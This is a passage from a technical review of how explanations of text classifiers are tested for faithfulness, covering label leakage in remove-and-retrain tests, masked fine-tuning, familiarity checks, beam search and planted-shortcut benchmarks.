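Masking can add information about a text's label, although ROAR and Recursive ROAR both assume that it only removes information. Testers often compute the explanation for the correct label of each text, so the choice of words to mask can depend on that label. A retrained classifier may then learn to infer the label from which words are masked and which remain. This label leakage can keep performance high even when the masked words were important and nothing else in the text repeats them.

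### How masking "and" can raise accuracy

Madsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the word "and", which on its own predicts sentiment with 60% accuracy. This would happen if, for example, "and" occurred in 600 of 1,000 positive reviews and 400 of 1,000 negative ones. A classifier that answers "positive" whenever it sees "and", and "negative" otherwise, would correctly classify 600 reviews of each kind, or 60% of the total.

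Suppose the tester masks the words that most support the correct label, and "and" strongly supports the positive label. The tester then masks "and" in positive reviews but leaves it in negative ones, where it counts against the correct label.

After masking, "and" is visible in only 400 reviews, all of them negative. The retrained classifier can learn that a visible "and" means "negative" and label the other 1,600 reviews positive. It then classifies 400 negative and 1,000 positive reviews correctly, so accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, although the tester has only removed words.

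Accuracy can rise further if the classifier can tell which masks replaced "and". The surrounding grammar often shows this, as in "The plot is funny ____ moving". The classifier can then correctly label the 600 positive reviews where "and" is masked and the 400 negative reviews where it is visible. Of the 1,000 reviews that never contained the word, 600 are negative, so it labels them all negative. It therefore gets 1,600 of the 2,000 reviews right, or 80%.

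This kind of leak requires a ranking that changes with the label. Input times gradient and integrated gradients give signed scores, so a word that supports one label counts against the other. If f is the probability of a label and there are only two labels, the two gradients are opposites with the same length, so ranking words by gradient length gives the same order for either label. With three or more labels, as in SNLI and bAbI, these rankings can differ. The BiLSTM's attention weights do not depend on the label.

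### Explaining the correct label or the predicted one

Madsen and colleagues explain the correct label. This suits a removal test in one respect, because the test measures accuracy, and masking the evidence for the correct label is the most direct way to lower it. If the original classifier mislabelled a text, the words behind its prediction support the wrong label, and masking them might even help the retrained classifier.

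The drawback is that the original classifier did not have the true label when it made its prediction. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call an importance measure class-dependent if its scores change with the label it explains. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are all class-dependent. They prove that such a measure, given the true label, can select words that predict the label better than the whole text does. A measure that doesn't use the true label cannot do this on average.

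Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient whose discharge summary indicates a 55% chance of returning to hospital and includes the note "pt denies chest pain". An explanation of the label "readmitted" might leave out "denies", because that word counts against readmission, and the selected words could then make the chance look like 80%. They compared ten measures on three clinical datasets, one of them text, and report that popular class-dependent measures leaked the true label.

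Explaining the predicted label avoids using outside information, because the classifier computes its prediction from the text. But the masks can reveal that prediction, which is usually right. The table shows how accurately a retrained classifier could label the example's reviews using only "and" and its masks. The second row assumes that the original classifier also uses other words and labels 90% of the reviews in each group correctly.

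| Label the tester explains | Retrained classifier sees only which "and"s survive | It also recognises masks that replaced "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 70% | 80% |
| Predicted label, original classifier 90% accurate | 65% | 75% |
| Predicted label, original classifier uses only "and" | 50% | 60% |

With the 90% accurate classifier, switching to the predicted label lowers the accuracy a retrained classifier can get from "and" by only five points. More importantly, it limits the leak, because the masked text can't contain more information about the label than the intact text did, whereas an explanation of the correct label could in principle lift a retrained classifier to 100%.

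Overfitting complicates the choice. A fine-tuned classifier's predicted labels are often correct for nearly all its training texts, but less often for test texts. The retrained classifier may therefore learn to rely too heavily on the masks, which can lead to wrong labels at test time. The tester could reduce this mismatch by training one classifier on each half of the training set and using it to explain the other half.

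Jethani and colleagues also warn that explanations of predicted labels can mislead readers. If a model gives a patient a 52% risk of dying, a clinician who reads only the highlighted passages may miss evidence that points the other way and think the risk is higher than the model estimated.

### Where leakage has appeared

Madsen and colleagues report signs of leakage in two of their text experiments. RoBERTa's performance on bAbI 3 rose at 60% masking, and the BiLSTM also showed leakage on SNLI under plain ROAR. Redundancy can explain a flat curve, but not a rise in performance as more words are masked. A rise within the confidence interval may still be due to chance.

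The BiLSTM's performance on SNLI can drop by only 11 points, so a leak that added three points to the explanation curve would hide more than a quarter of that drop.

Leakage disappears at 100% masking, because every text of a given length then has the same pattern. At lower levels, there are more than enough patterns for each of the classifier's two or three labels to have its own. A 20-word sentence has 190 possible patterns with 2 words masked and 184,756 with 10 masked. Leakage therefore depends on whether the explanation links patterns to labels consistently enough for the retrained classifier to learn the link.

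Recomputing the explanation may remove a leak in the next round. In the example, the retrained classifier treats a visible "and" as evidence for "negative", so the next ranking puts the word high in the 400 negative reviews and the tester masks it there too. But each round can create a new leak through another word, which could make the recursive curve rise temporarily in the middle.

The largest measured leak comes from images. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on only the masks, without any pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. When the masks came from integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over noisy copies of an image, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

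The mask pattern can predict the class even if the tester doesn't reveal the correct label. Rong and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so the mask covers that side. A retrained classifier can then use the mask's position to classify the picture, so accuracy doesn't drop even though the explanation is correct. Something similar could happen in text if the verdict usually came in the first sentence of positive reviews and the last sentence of negative ones.

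Other explanation methods learn to encode the label in their choice of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that train two networks together, one to select the important features and the other to predict the label from them. The first network can classify the input itself and pass the label to the second through the features it selects. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the L2X method reached 96.0% accuracy with only one pixel selected from each 784-pixel image. Accuracy fell to 11.4%, close to chance for ten digits, when a classifier trained on randomly masked images was given the same selections.

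The 2021 paper warns that the new classifier ROAR trains can learn these hidden codes, because its training data contains the masks that carry them. Gradients and attention are less likely to produce such an efficient code, since nobody trains them to pass labels to a second network. Leakage is likely to be a much larger problem in tests of a learned word selector.

### Whether leakage can make a measure look better

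Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can only make an importance measure look less faithful. This is largely right for ROAR on masked text. Leakage helps the retrained classifier under explanation-based masks but not under random ones, so the explanation curve rises towards the random curve and the gap between them shrinks.

A formula in Rong and colleagues' paper supports the argument. It uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let x′ be the masked input, C the correct label and M the pattern of masks. Then:

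I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the total information that a retrained classifier can use. The first term on the right is what the surviving content adds once the mask pattern is known, and the second is what the pattern reveals by itself. The last term is what the pattern could still add once the masked input is known. A reserved mask token makes the whole pattern visible in the input, so the last term is zero and the total includes all the information in the pattern, which can't be negative.

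The image experiments also show that a leak can make a measure look worse. Rong and colleagues compared integrated gradients with three variants, filling the removed pixels with a fixed value and retraining. The SmoothGrad variant came last when they removed the most important pixels first, but first when they removed the least important first. Leakage explains both results, because it kept accuracy high whichever pixels were missing. After they changed the filling to hide which pixels were missing, the SmoothGrad variant came first in both orders.

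Rong and colleagues' filling method estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. With this method, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61 across eight explanation methods. They built a version of the test, ROAD, on this filling method, and image researchers still use it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies ROAD specifically to limit leakage through the shape of the removed pixels.

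The text equivalent would be to fill the gaps with plausible words, but they could restore the missing evidence. Given "The movie is ____. I really liked it", RoBERTa might well predict "great" or "good", and the test would no longer measure the effect of removing the original word.

Madsen and colleagues' claim has limits even if leakage always raises the curve under ROAR:

- A leak that affects one importance measure more than another can change their order. On a task with three labels, gradients can leak the correct label in a way that attention cannot, so attention may look better by comparison.
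- In a test of sufficiency, where only the top-ranked words stay visible, a leak makes the explanation look better. This is how L2X obtained its 96%.
- Without retraining, masking the evidence for the correct label can exaggerate the drop. The classifier that uses only "and" would label all 1,000 positive reviews negative after masking, while still mislabelling the 400 negative reviews with a visible "and". Its accuracy would fall from 60% to 30%, well below guessing. A retrained classifier could reach 70% on the same masked reviews.

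### Rankings that score well without describing the model

A measure can also look too good under ROAR for a reason unrelated to leakage. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed the heat maps that importance measures produce for images. The smoothing used only the finished map, not the picture, the label or the classifier, so it could not add information about how the classifier worked and could easily destroy some. If ROAR measured only that information, the smoothed maps should not have scored better.

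They usually scored better. Song and colleagues made 81 comparisons, covering nine kinds of map, three image datasets and three levels of removal, and averaged each result over five runs. Taking the highest value in each small neighbourhood lowered the retrained accuracy in 74 comparisons, and a Gaussian blur did so in 76. The comparisons are not independent and some differences are small, but the direction is very consistent.

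They think this happens because smoothing makes the removed pixels cluster together. A classifier can often infer a missing pixel from the pixels around it, but not a missing patch. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, a network retrained with half of each picture's pixels removed at random reached 71.0% accuracy. When the removed half was one random rectangle instead, accuracy was 28.2%. Neither procedure used the classifier to choose which pixels to remove, so the shape of the removed area alone lowered accuracy by more than 42 points.

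A small example in the same paper shows the problem without images. Each input has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals the first feature. One model relies on the first feature and another on the second. For each model, a faithful explanation gives a score of 2 to the feature the model uses and a score of 1 to the other.

The tester removes the higher-scoring feature and retrains. For the model that uses the first feature, this removes all information about the label, so accuracy falls to 50%. For the model that uses the second feature, the tester removes that one and leaves the first, so the retrained classifier reaches 100%. Both explanations are faithful, and the average accuracy after retraining is 75%.

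Song and colleagues then replace both scores with their sum, which is always 3, and subtract a small amount from the second. The first feature now always ranks highest for both models. Accuracy falls to 50% for both, so the altered explanation gets the better ROAR score, although it no longer contains any information about which model it describes.

The model that uses the second feature is no better than guessing, and training would normally produce a better one, but the same error can occur with a useful classifier. Suppose that "great" alone allows 85% accuracy on a set of reviews, "liked" alone allows 75%, and a classifier happens to use only "liked". Masking by a faithful ranking removes "liked", so the retrained classifier uses "great" and reaches 85%. Masking by a wrong ranking that puts "great" first leaves "liked", so the retrained classifier reaches only 75%, and this lower accuracy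 gives the wrong ranking the better score.

These results are compatible with those of Madsen and colleagues because the two mechanisms push accuracy in opposite directions. In label leakage, the masks add information about the label and keep accuracy too high. In the two-feature example, the altered ranking removes more information about the label than a faithful ranking would, so accuracy falls further. The altered ranking therefore scores better on ROAR, which, as in Hooker and colleagues' toy data, tests which features a retrained model needs rather than which ones the original model used.

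Song and colleagues also treat their finding as separate from mask leakage. A blurred mask shows less detail, so smoothing might also reduce leakage, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When they repeated the comparisons with ROAD, which is designed to hide the masks, smoothing still lowered accuracy in 76 and 78 of the 81 cases.

They tested only images and note that the bias may take a different form in text. Neighbouring pixels are very similar (Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-10), while neighbouring words usually differ. The nearest equivalent in text would be to average each word's score with those of its neighbours, so that the tester masks whole phrases. This might remove "not very good" in one step and lower performance more than masking "good" alone, without adding any information about the classifier.

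### A classifier that sees only the masks

Two controls can help a tester decide how far to trust a retraining result. To look for leakage, the tester can repeat Rong and colleagues' mask-only experiment on text:

1. Take the masked training and test texts at one level, such as 50%.
2. Leave the mask tokens where they are and replace every visible word with a second neutral token.
3. Train a new classifier on these patterns and measure its performance.
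4. Compare it with the fully masked baseline.

For paired tasks, the tester should leave the second text unchanged in both versions, so the comparison isolates what the masks in the main text add. Performance clearly above the baseline means the positions of the masks help predict the label. Five training runs per level are enough for each importance measure. The tester can start with the levels where the removal curve rises or stays flat.

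Rong and colleagues ran this control only on images. It may detect less in text, so a low score doesn't rule out leakage. In the "and" example, the masks could fall in the same positions in positive and negative reviews. The mask-only classifier would then score 50%, even though a classifier that also sees the surviving words can reach 80%.

A simple count covers much of this gap and requires no training. For each common word and each label, the tester divides the number of texts in which the word is masked by the number that originally contained it. In the example, "and" is masked in all 600 positive reviews that contained it and in none of the 400 negative ones. A retrained classifier can exploit large differences like this, especially when they affect frequent words.

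If either check suggests leakage, the tester can rerun the removal test with explanations of the predicted label. A noticeably lower explanation curve suggests that the correct label was leaking. If the curve doesn't change, the positions of the evidence or a leak of the predicted label may still be affecting it.

### A ranking that never sees the model

The other control addresses the problem that Song and colleagues found. The tester ranks words by how well they predict the label in the training data, without using any classifier, and puts this model-blind ranking through the same removal test. Mutual information gives a suitable score:

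I(W; Y) = Σ p(w, y) log₂ [p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y))]

Here W records whether a word occurs in a text, Y is the label, and the sum covers every combination of their values. A word that perfectly separated two equally common labels would score 1 bit. "And" scores only about 0.03 bits in the example, because it occurs in 60% of positive and 40% of negative reviews. After the tester masks it in the positive reviews alone, the visible copies score about 0.24 bits, so the masking has added about 0.21 bits.

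The score has no sign and is the same for every text, so it doesn't reveal a review's label the way an explanation of the correct label can. The tester should compute it from the training texts only and apply the same list to the test texts.

Such a ranking may well pass ROAR. Masking the words most closely tied to the label should usually harm a retrained classifier more than masking random ones, so the ranking's curve will fall below the random baseline. But the ranking can't faithfully explain any particular classifier, because it would be the same for all of them. Beating random removal is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems.

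At least one ranking that doesn't use the model has already been tested on text. The October 2021 first version of Madsen and colleagues' paper used mutual information as a baseline alongside attention, gradients and integrated gradients. The baseline appears in the abstract without a score.

If an importance measure lowers performance clearly more than the mutual-information ranking does, it captures information that word counts miss. That information may still be about the data rather than the classifier. For example, a measure that takes context into account can give "good" less weight after "not", whereas the mutual-information ranking scores every "good" the same.

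If the two curves are equally low, the importance measure may still be faithful. A well-trained classifier should rely on many of the words that best predict the label, so a correct explanation will often resemble the model-blind ranking. But when the curves match, the retraining test gives no separate evidence that this classifier used the highlighted words.

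## Test without retraining the model

Label leakage arises because ROAR trains new classifiers on texts masked according to an explanation. A tester can avoid it by training a single classifier to handle masked text, which Madsen and colleagues call masked fine-tuning, and then using the explanation to mask only the test inputs. Users would deploy this same classifier, so the result describes that classifier rather than a type of model.

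### Masked fine-tuning

1. Take a batch of training texts and leave half of them intact.
2. For each text in the other half, draw a masking rate at random between 0% and 100%, and mask each word with that probability.
3. Train the classifier on the whole batch, with the original labels.
4. Make two copies of the validation set, one intact and one masked in the same random way. After training, keep the version of the classifier that performed best on the two copies together.

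Madsen and colleagues found that leaving half the training texts unmasked preserved overall performance on ordinary text across 16 datasets, and slightly improved it on some tasks. When they masked every training text, performance fell and training often failed to converge. Even with half the texts unmasked, the larger RoBERTa model failed to converge on bAbI 2 and bAbI 3 in up to three of five runs. Masked fine-tuning can also take about twice as many passes through the data as ordinary fine-tuning.

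The masked half has a clear effect on fully masked text, where an ordinarily fine-tuned RoBERTa did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the new classifier did at least as well as that guess.

Fully masked texts are rare in this training, however. The chance of masking every word in an n-word text, averaged over all masking rates, is 1/(n + 1). This is one in 21 masked texts for a 20-word sentence and one in 513 for a 512-token hospital record. Diabetes has 8,066 training records, and half are masked, so about eight records per pass are fully masked. For long texts, the fully masked baseline is therefore worth checking against a classifier trained only on fully masked texts.

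### Masking the test texts

After masked fine-tuning, the tester ranks and masks the words of the test texts in rounds of 10%, as in Recursive ROAR, but uses the same classifier in every round. The random baseline masks randomly chosen words and uses this classifier too.

Five training runs, one per seed, are enough for any number of importance measures, whereas Recursive ROAR requires 45 per measure. Computing the explanations then takes most of the time. For one seed of the smaller RoBERTa on IMDB, Madsen and colleagues report 1 hour 44 minutes for fine-tuning, about half an hour for gradients and 25 hours for leave-one-out.

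The main drawback of masked fine-tuning is that the developer has to plan for the test before training. If an ordinary classifier is already in use, masked fine-tuning produces a different one, and test results for the new classifier don't carry over to the original.

### Checking that masked texts look familiar

Random masks in training may differ from the masks that an explanation chooses, so Madsen and colleagues also check whether the classifier treats explanation-masked texts as familiar. They use MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), a statistical test from computer vision. It compares activations, the numbers that a network computes internally, with those from the validation set:

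1. Run the classifier on validation texts that have been through the same random masking. For each activation, record its highest value in each text.
2. Do the same for a masked test text, and calculate how unusual each value is. If only 1% of validation texts had a value as low, or as high, the p-value is 0.01.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method, and then combine the layers by Fisher's method.
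4. Combine the results for all test texts by Simes's method again. A final p-value below 0.05 counts as a sign of unfamiliar input.

MaSF combines p-values because a network has thousands of activations, and some will look unusual by chance. Simes's method sorts N p-values from smallest to largest and takes the minimum of pᵢN/i. For p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.20, the candidates are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20, so the combined value is 0.03. Fisher's method combines the p-values from all layers as −2 Σ ln pᵢ. At both stages, MaSF compares the combined value with those from validation texts to obtain a new p-value.

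Masked texts passed the test consistently only after masked fine-tuning. On a few datasets, including bAbI 2, fully masked texts failed even with the new classifier. Madsen and colleagues consider this a false alarm, because the validation data contains very few fully masked texts and the classifier performed as expected on them.

Passing the MaSF test cannot prove that the inputs are familiar. Familiarity is the null hypothesis, so a high p-value means only that there is no strong evidence against it. The test could miss a real difference if the validation set is small or if an unusual pattern leaves the highest activations unchanged. MaSF also doesn't use the classifier's predictions, so the tester needs the performance results as well.

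### Scores compared with Recursive ROAR

Madsen and colleagues tested RoBERTa models with 125 million and 355 million parameters on 16 datasets, with five seeds each. They included nine importance measures, counting signed and absolute versions of the same method separately. A signed measure separates words that support a label from words that count against it, while an absolute measure ranks words only by the size of their effect.

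The table gives RACU for the smaller RoBERTa. RACU is the area between the random and explanation curves, as a percentage of the largest area expected. The integrated gradients results are for the absolute version.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients, masked fine-tuning | Integrated gradients, Recursive ROAR | Gradient, masked fine-tuning | Gradient, Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 40.4 | 26.1 |
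| IMDB | 35.4 | 35.1 | 47.8 | 25.4 |
| SNLI | 62.3 | 56.7 | 62.2 | 50.7 |
| Anemia | 52.1 | 12.5 | 62.1 | 18.2 |
| Diabetes | 90.5 | 26.1 | 91.8 | 57.9 |
| bAbI 1 | 93.7 | 48.2 | 91.9 | 64.2 |
| bAbI 2 | 98.3 | 42.0 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| bAbI 3 | 100.9 | −27.9 | 97.3 | 34.0 |

Masked fine-tuning gave the higher score in every row, though the difference for integrated gradients on IMDB was negligible. Its scores also varied less between seeds, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the absence of label leakage.

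They call the comparison imperfect for two reasons. Recursive ROAR leaks the correct label, which can lower its scores, and the two tests evaluate explanations of different models, only one of which had masked fine-tuning. The metrics also differ, with accuracy for SST2 and macro-F1 for the earlier SST results, and integrated gradients used 20 points instead of 50.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful. They may be right, since earlier work on images found that gradients behave better on robust models. But scores would probably rise even if the explanations were no better. In case A of the film review, masking "great" disables a fixed classifier at once, whereas a retrained one relies on "liked" instead. The tester could separate the two effects only by running the same test on an ordinary RoBERTa, where unfamiliar masks would make the result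 invalid.

Much of leave-one-out's advantage comes from its signs, which show which way each word pushes the prediction, so the finding that it and other masking-based measures are the most faithful also needs qualification. With signs, leave-one-out scored 171.3% on SST2, compared with 105.6% for integrated gradients. Without signs, it did worse than the plain gradient on IMDB (39.8% against 47.8%) and Anemia (49.2% against 62.1%).

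### Why scores can exceed 100%

An explanation gets a perfect RACU score if it immediately lowers performance to the fully masked baseline. Performance can fall further if a signed measure is used to mask only the words that support the correct label. In the review "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful", masking "wonderful" leaves "thin", and the classifier may now predict "negative". Over many reviews, accuracy can fall below chance.

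The highest score on SST2, 187.3%, came from beam search, which searches for the most damaging order in which to mask the words. The area between its curve and the random curve was 56.4 points. Dividing this by 1.873 puts the random curve about 30 points above the fully masked baseline on average, so the beam-search curve must have averaged about 26 points below that baseline. If the baseline was close to the majority guess of 51%, the classifier's average accuracy along that curve was about 25%.

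A score above 100% is evidence that the chosen words affect the classifier, but it doesn't make the explanation "better than perfect". The score can also be large because the random curve is already close to the baseline. On RTE, beam search reached 399.7% with a smaller area than on SST2, because the random curve averaged only about 13 points above the baseline. A fair comparison is between signed measures, preferably with the plain area reported as well.

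### Which confounds remain

This test avoids leakage into a retrained model because it doesn't retrain one. The masks used in masked fine-tuning are random, so the classifier can't learn from their positions which label an explanation was meant to support. The test also avoids the reversed ranking from the previous section, in which a classifier used only "liked" although "great" predicted the label better. Masking "liked" now harms the classifier but masking "great" doesn't, so the faithful ranking gets the better score.

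When words are redundant, importance scores still have to be recomputed after each masking step. Training on random masks tends to turn case A into case B, where leave-one-out gives neither word a high score until the other is masked. Beam search doesn't need this recomputation because it already accounts for earlier masks when it chooses the next word.

Text length and the second text of a pair can still distort this test. Masking preserves the length of each text, and Madsen and colleagues still mask only the first text of a pair. The 62% for gradients on SNLI therefore concerns only the premise words, and is measured within the drop that is possible while the hypothesis stays visible. The tester should run the earlier checks for both confounds before using this test.

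### Two tasks that seem to depend on a few words

On Diabetes and bAbI 2, most absolute measures scored about 90% or more. Madsen and colleagues infer that only a few words are critical in these tasks, which may make them poor benchmarks. They add that this may be acceptable for Diabetes if those words should decide the diagnosis.

The scores support a slightly weaker claim. On Diabetes, performance starts at 76% and can fall to about 45%. With steps of 10%, a ranking that reached this minimum at the first step would score about 93%, since both curves start from the same point. The gradient scored 91.8%, so almost all of the drop came within the first 10%. That is up to 51 tokens of a 512-token record, and we can't tell from the score how many of them mattered.

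This is compatible with the earlier evidence of redundancy in Diabetes. A fixed classifier may depend on a small group of words even though the record contains other evidence that a retrained classifier could learn to use. That would help explain why integrated gradients scored 90.5% here and 26.1% under Recursive ROAR.

On bAbI 2, the same calculation gives a limit of about 86%, yet integrated gradients scored 98.3% without using signs. The curve must have dipped below the fully masked baseline, possibly because the remaining text is misleading. If John carries a football to the kitchen and then to the garden, masking "garden" may lead the classifier to answer "kitchen", whereas a guess with everything masked would sometimes be right. Scores close to 100% on this task therefore don't mean that the ranking is almost perfect.

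Both tasks are also poor at separating good measures from mediocre ones. The absolute measures on Diabetes all scored between 87.9% and 91.8%.

### Training on fixed amounts of masking

In 2021, Hase and colleagues proposed a similar method called Counterfactual Training. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

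The altered training copies had fixed amounts of text removed, always at least half the words, but comprehensiveness removes as little as 5%. A classifier trained on both intact texts and texts with half their words removed may still work well with smaller removals, but masked fine-tuning avoids this uncertainty by training on every removal rate.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words. For ordinary models, the best were replacing the words with a mask token and stopping the network from attending to them. Replacing word representations with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 10.45 points more than using mask tokens did. After Counterfactual Training, the differences between methods almost vanished. The choice of method therefore matters most when testers have to use an ordinary classifier.

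Their results also suggest a tougher random baseline, the best of many random selections of words, because an importance measure that outperforms a single random selection may still lose to it. They gave each method about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation, which random search used to try many selections and keep the best. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Only Parallel Local Search, which starts from ten random selections and keeps changes that improve the score, consistently beat random search.

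### Searching for the best score

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, propose searching directly for the word ranking with the best test score instead of inventing an importance measure and testing it afterwards. They use beam search, which Madsen and colleagues later adopted. The search tries every word as the first to remove, keeps a fixed number of the best choices, extends each by every remaining word, and repeats this until it has ranked every word.

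On SST with a RoBERTa classifier, beam search scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.682 for LIME and 0.218 for a random ranking. It also had the best sufficiency score (lower is better), at 0.020 compared with 0.033 for LIME.

Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that beam search exploits flaws in the score it optimises. It also did well on average on other measures and was competitive in tests with known answers. But they deleted words from the input of an ordinary classifier and treated the unfamiliarity of the resulting text as a separate issue, so their search could favour deletions that merely confuse the model. Masked fine-tuning reduces this risk, so it makes sense to combine it with beam search.

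Redundancy can still slow a narrow beam search. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one adjective changes nothing. If each adjective is enough alone, removing any two changes nothing either. The sentence has eight tokens, counting the comma, so there are 28 possible pairs, all tied. A beam of ten may discard the three pairs that contain two adjectives, and the search then takes longer to remove all three adjectives.

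Beam search is also slow because the number of predictions grows with the square of the text length, so Madsen and colleagues did not use it on IMDB, bAbI 3 or either hospital dataset. Even where they used it, a simpler measure sometimes scored higher because the beam width was limited. On BoolQ, for example, signed leave-one-out scored 323.1% and beam search 261.4%.

### Testing a fine-tuned copy

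*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) leaves the deployed classifier unchanged and tests explanations on a copy fine-tuned on randomly masked inputs, so that the copy is familiar with masking. The test removes only a random subset of the highlighted words, never a larger share than the maximum removed in training. The same copy can be used for every importance measure, and because no explanation influences its training, labels can't leak through the masks. However, the results apply to the copy, which may use different evidence from the original.

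Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by adding increasing amounts of random noise to explanations from established importance measures, such as SmoothGrad-Squared for images and integrated gradients for text. A good test should rank the cleanest version first and the noisiest last. On image data, F-Fidelity recovered this order much more reliably than ROAR. On the text datasets SST2 and BoolQ, an ordinary removal test without fine-tuning did about as well as F-Fidelity. For many language tasks, they therefore recommend first checking how well the classifier copes with random masking, then using a simpler test.

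This seems to conflict with the results of Hase and colleagues, who saw comprehensiveness on BoolQ change by more than 20 points after training with masks. Both findings can be true, because unfamiliar inputs may inflate every score without changing their order. Ranking six versions of one explanation by how much noise they contain is also easy, so success at it doesn't show that an ordinary test can separate two importance measures of similar quality, or that the size of its scores means much.

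### Extending the tests to generative models

RoBERTa's original training included a mask token, but most models that generate text from left to right don't have one. Madsen and colleagues left such models to future work but suggested either adding masks to the input during training or telling an instruction-following model in the prompt that some words are redacted. A brief search found no repeat of the 16-dataset comparison on a generative model.

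Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses parts of the problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness as requiring that importance scores predict the effect of changing the input, within a stated tolerance, and that the model has seen such changes in training. For masking, the model must have been trained on masked contexts.

Other tests use models without such training. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests explanations of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 by replacing prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, in order of importance, and measuring how far the probability of the output falls. The paper's method scored best in all 40 comparisons on two question sets. But a prompt full of end-of-sequence tokens may be as different from these models' training data as a masked review is from an ordinary classifier's, so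 part of the fall may come from the unusual input rather than from lost information.

A test that alters tokens in proportion to their importance scores can also remove more information for one importance measure than for another, because one measure may concentrate its scores on a few tokens while another spreads them widely. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* corrects for the expected loss of information, much as a removal test on classifiers masks the same share of words for every measure.

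A model can replace removed information with what it learned in training, much as it can with a second text in the input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes selected sentences from a prompt and measures how much the generated text changes. On WikiBio, a set of biographies, removal had a limited effect whichever method selected the sentences, because the model could write plausible text without them. If the model learned a famous person's birthplace in training, removing the sentence that states it may change nothing, even if the model used that sentence when it was in the prompt.

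The tester also has to specify more when the model is generative. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation must state which output it explains, which inputs can receive credit and what stays fixed, and that the test must alter the eligible inputs and measure the same output. For text classification, the output could be the probability of the label word, and the eligible inputs could be the words of the review. The instructions and any worked examples in the prompt would then stay visible, so the tester should measure how well the model predicts the label from them alone.

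## Compare the result with a planted shortcut

A removal test evaluates a ranking indirectly, because nobody knows which words the classifier used. A tester can create a case where the answer is known by planting a shortcut in the data, an artificial cue that decides the label. The tester then trains a classifier on the altered data, confirms that it relies on the cue, and checks whether the importance measure ranks the cue first.

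Bastings, Ebert and colleagues developed this test for text classification in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021; conference version 2022). The test is meant to help developers who use heat maps to check whether a classifier has learned a shortcut, such as the word "nobody" in SNLI hypotheses. For one film review containing the name "eastwood", four measures disagreed about how important the name was to a BERT classifier. The gradient gave the name the highest score of any token, integrated gradients gave it a middling score, and input times gradient and LIME gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names would not know which measure to believe.

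### Three kinds of cue

Bastings and colleagues built their cues from special tokens that never occurred in the original texts, such as #0 and #1:

- **Single token:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 decides the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

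The two-token cues imitate shortcuts that classifiers learn from real data. For example, classifiers trained on IMDB learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" means little without the other words.

The test has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of texts, insert the cue at random positions, and give each text the label that the cue dictates, whatever its original label was. Add these texts to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
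2. Build a separate test set in which every text contains a cue.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same type on the original data.
4. Check that the first classifier scores close to 100% on the cue test set and the second about 50%.
5. Compute the importance measure for the first classifier and see where it ranks the cue.

Bastings and colleagues applied all three cues to SST2, IMDB and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. They trained a BiLSTM and a BERT model for each of the nine combinations of cue and dataset. On the cue test sets, the BiLSTMs scored at least 99.8% and the BERT models at least 99.7%, while the classifiers trained on the original data all scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by an average of at most 0.6 points, so the classifiers trained with a cue had learned both the cue and the real task.

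These checks are weaker for the two-token cues. In the token-in-context test set, the context token is always present, so a classifier that looked only at #0 or #1 would also score 100%. To discourage this, Bastings and colleagues scattered single cue tokens through some of the ordinary training texts without changing their labels, but the two accuracy checks do not show whether that worked.

### How well the measures found the cue

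Precision is the share of the cue's tokens that the measure ranks first, for a single-token cue, or in the top two, for the others. Mean rank is the position of the cue's lowest-ranked token, averaged over texts. If a measure ranks one token of a pair first and the other 30th, its precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 30.

The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the datasets. Integrated gradients start from a mask token for BERT and an unknown-word token for the BiLSTM. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

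| Importance measure | BERT, single token | BERT, two tokens | BiLSTM, single token | BiLSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
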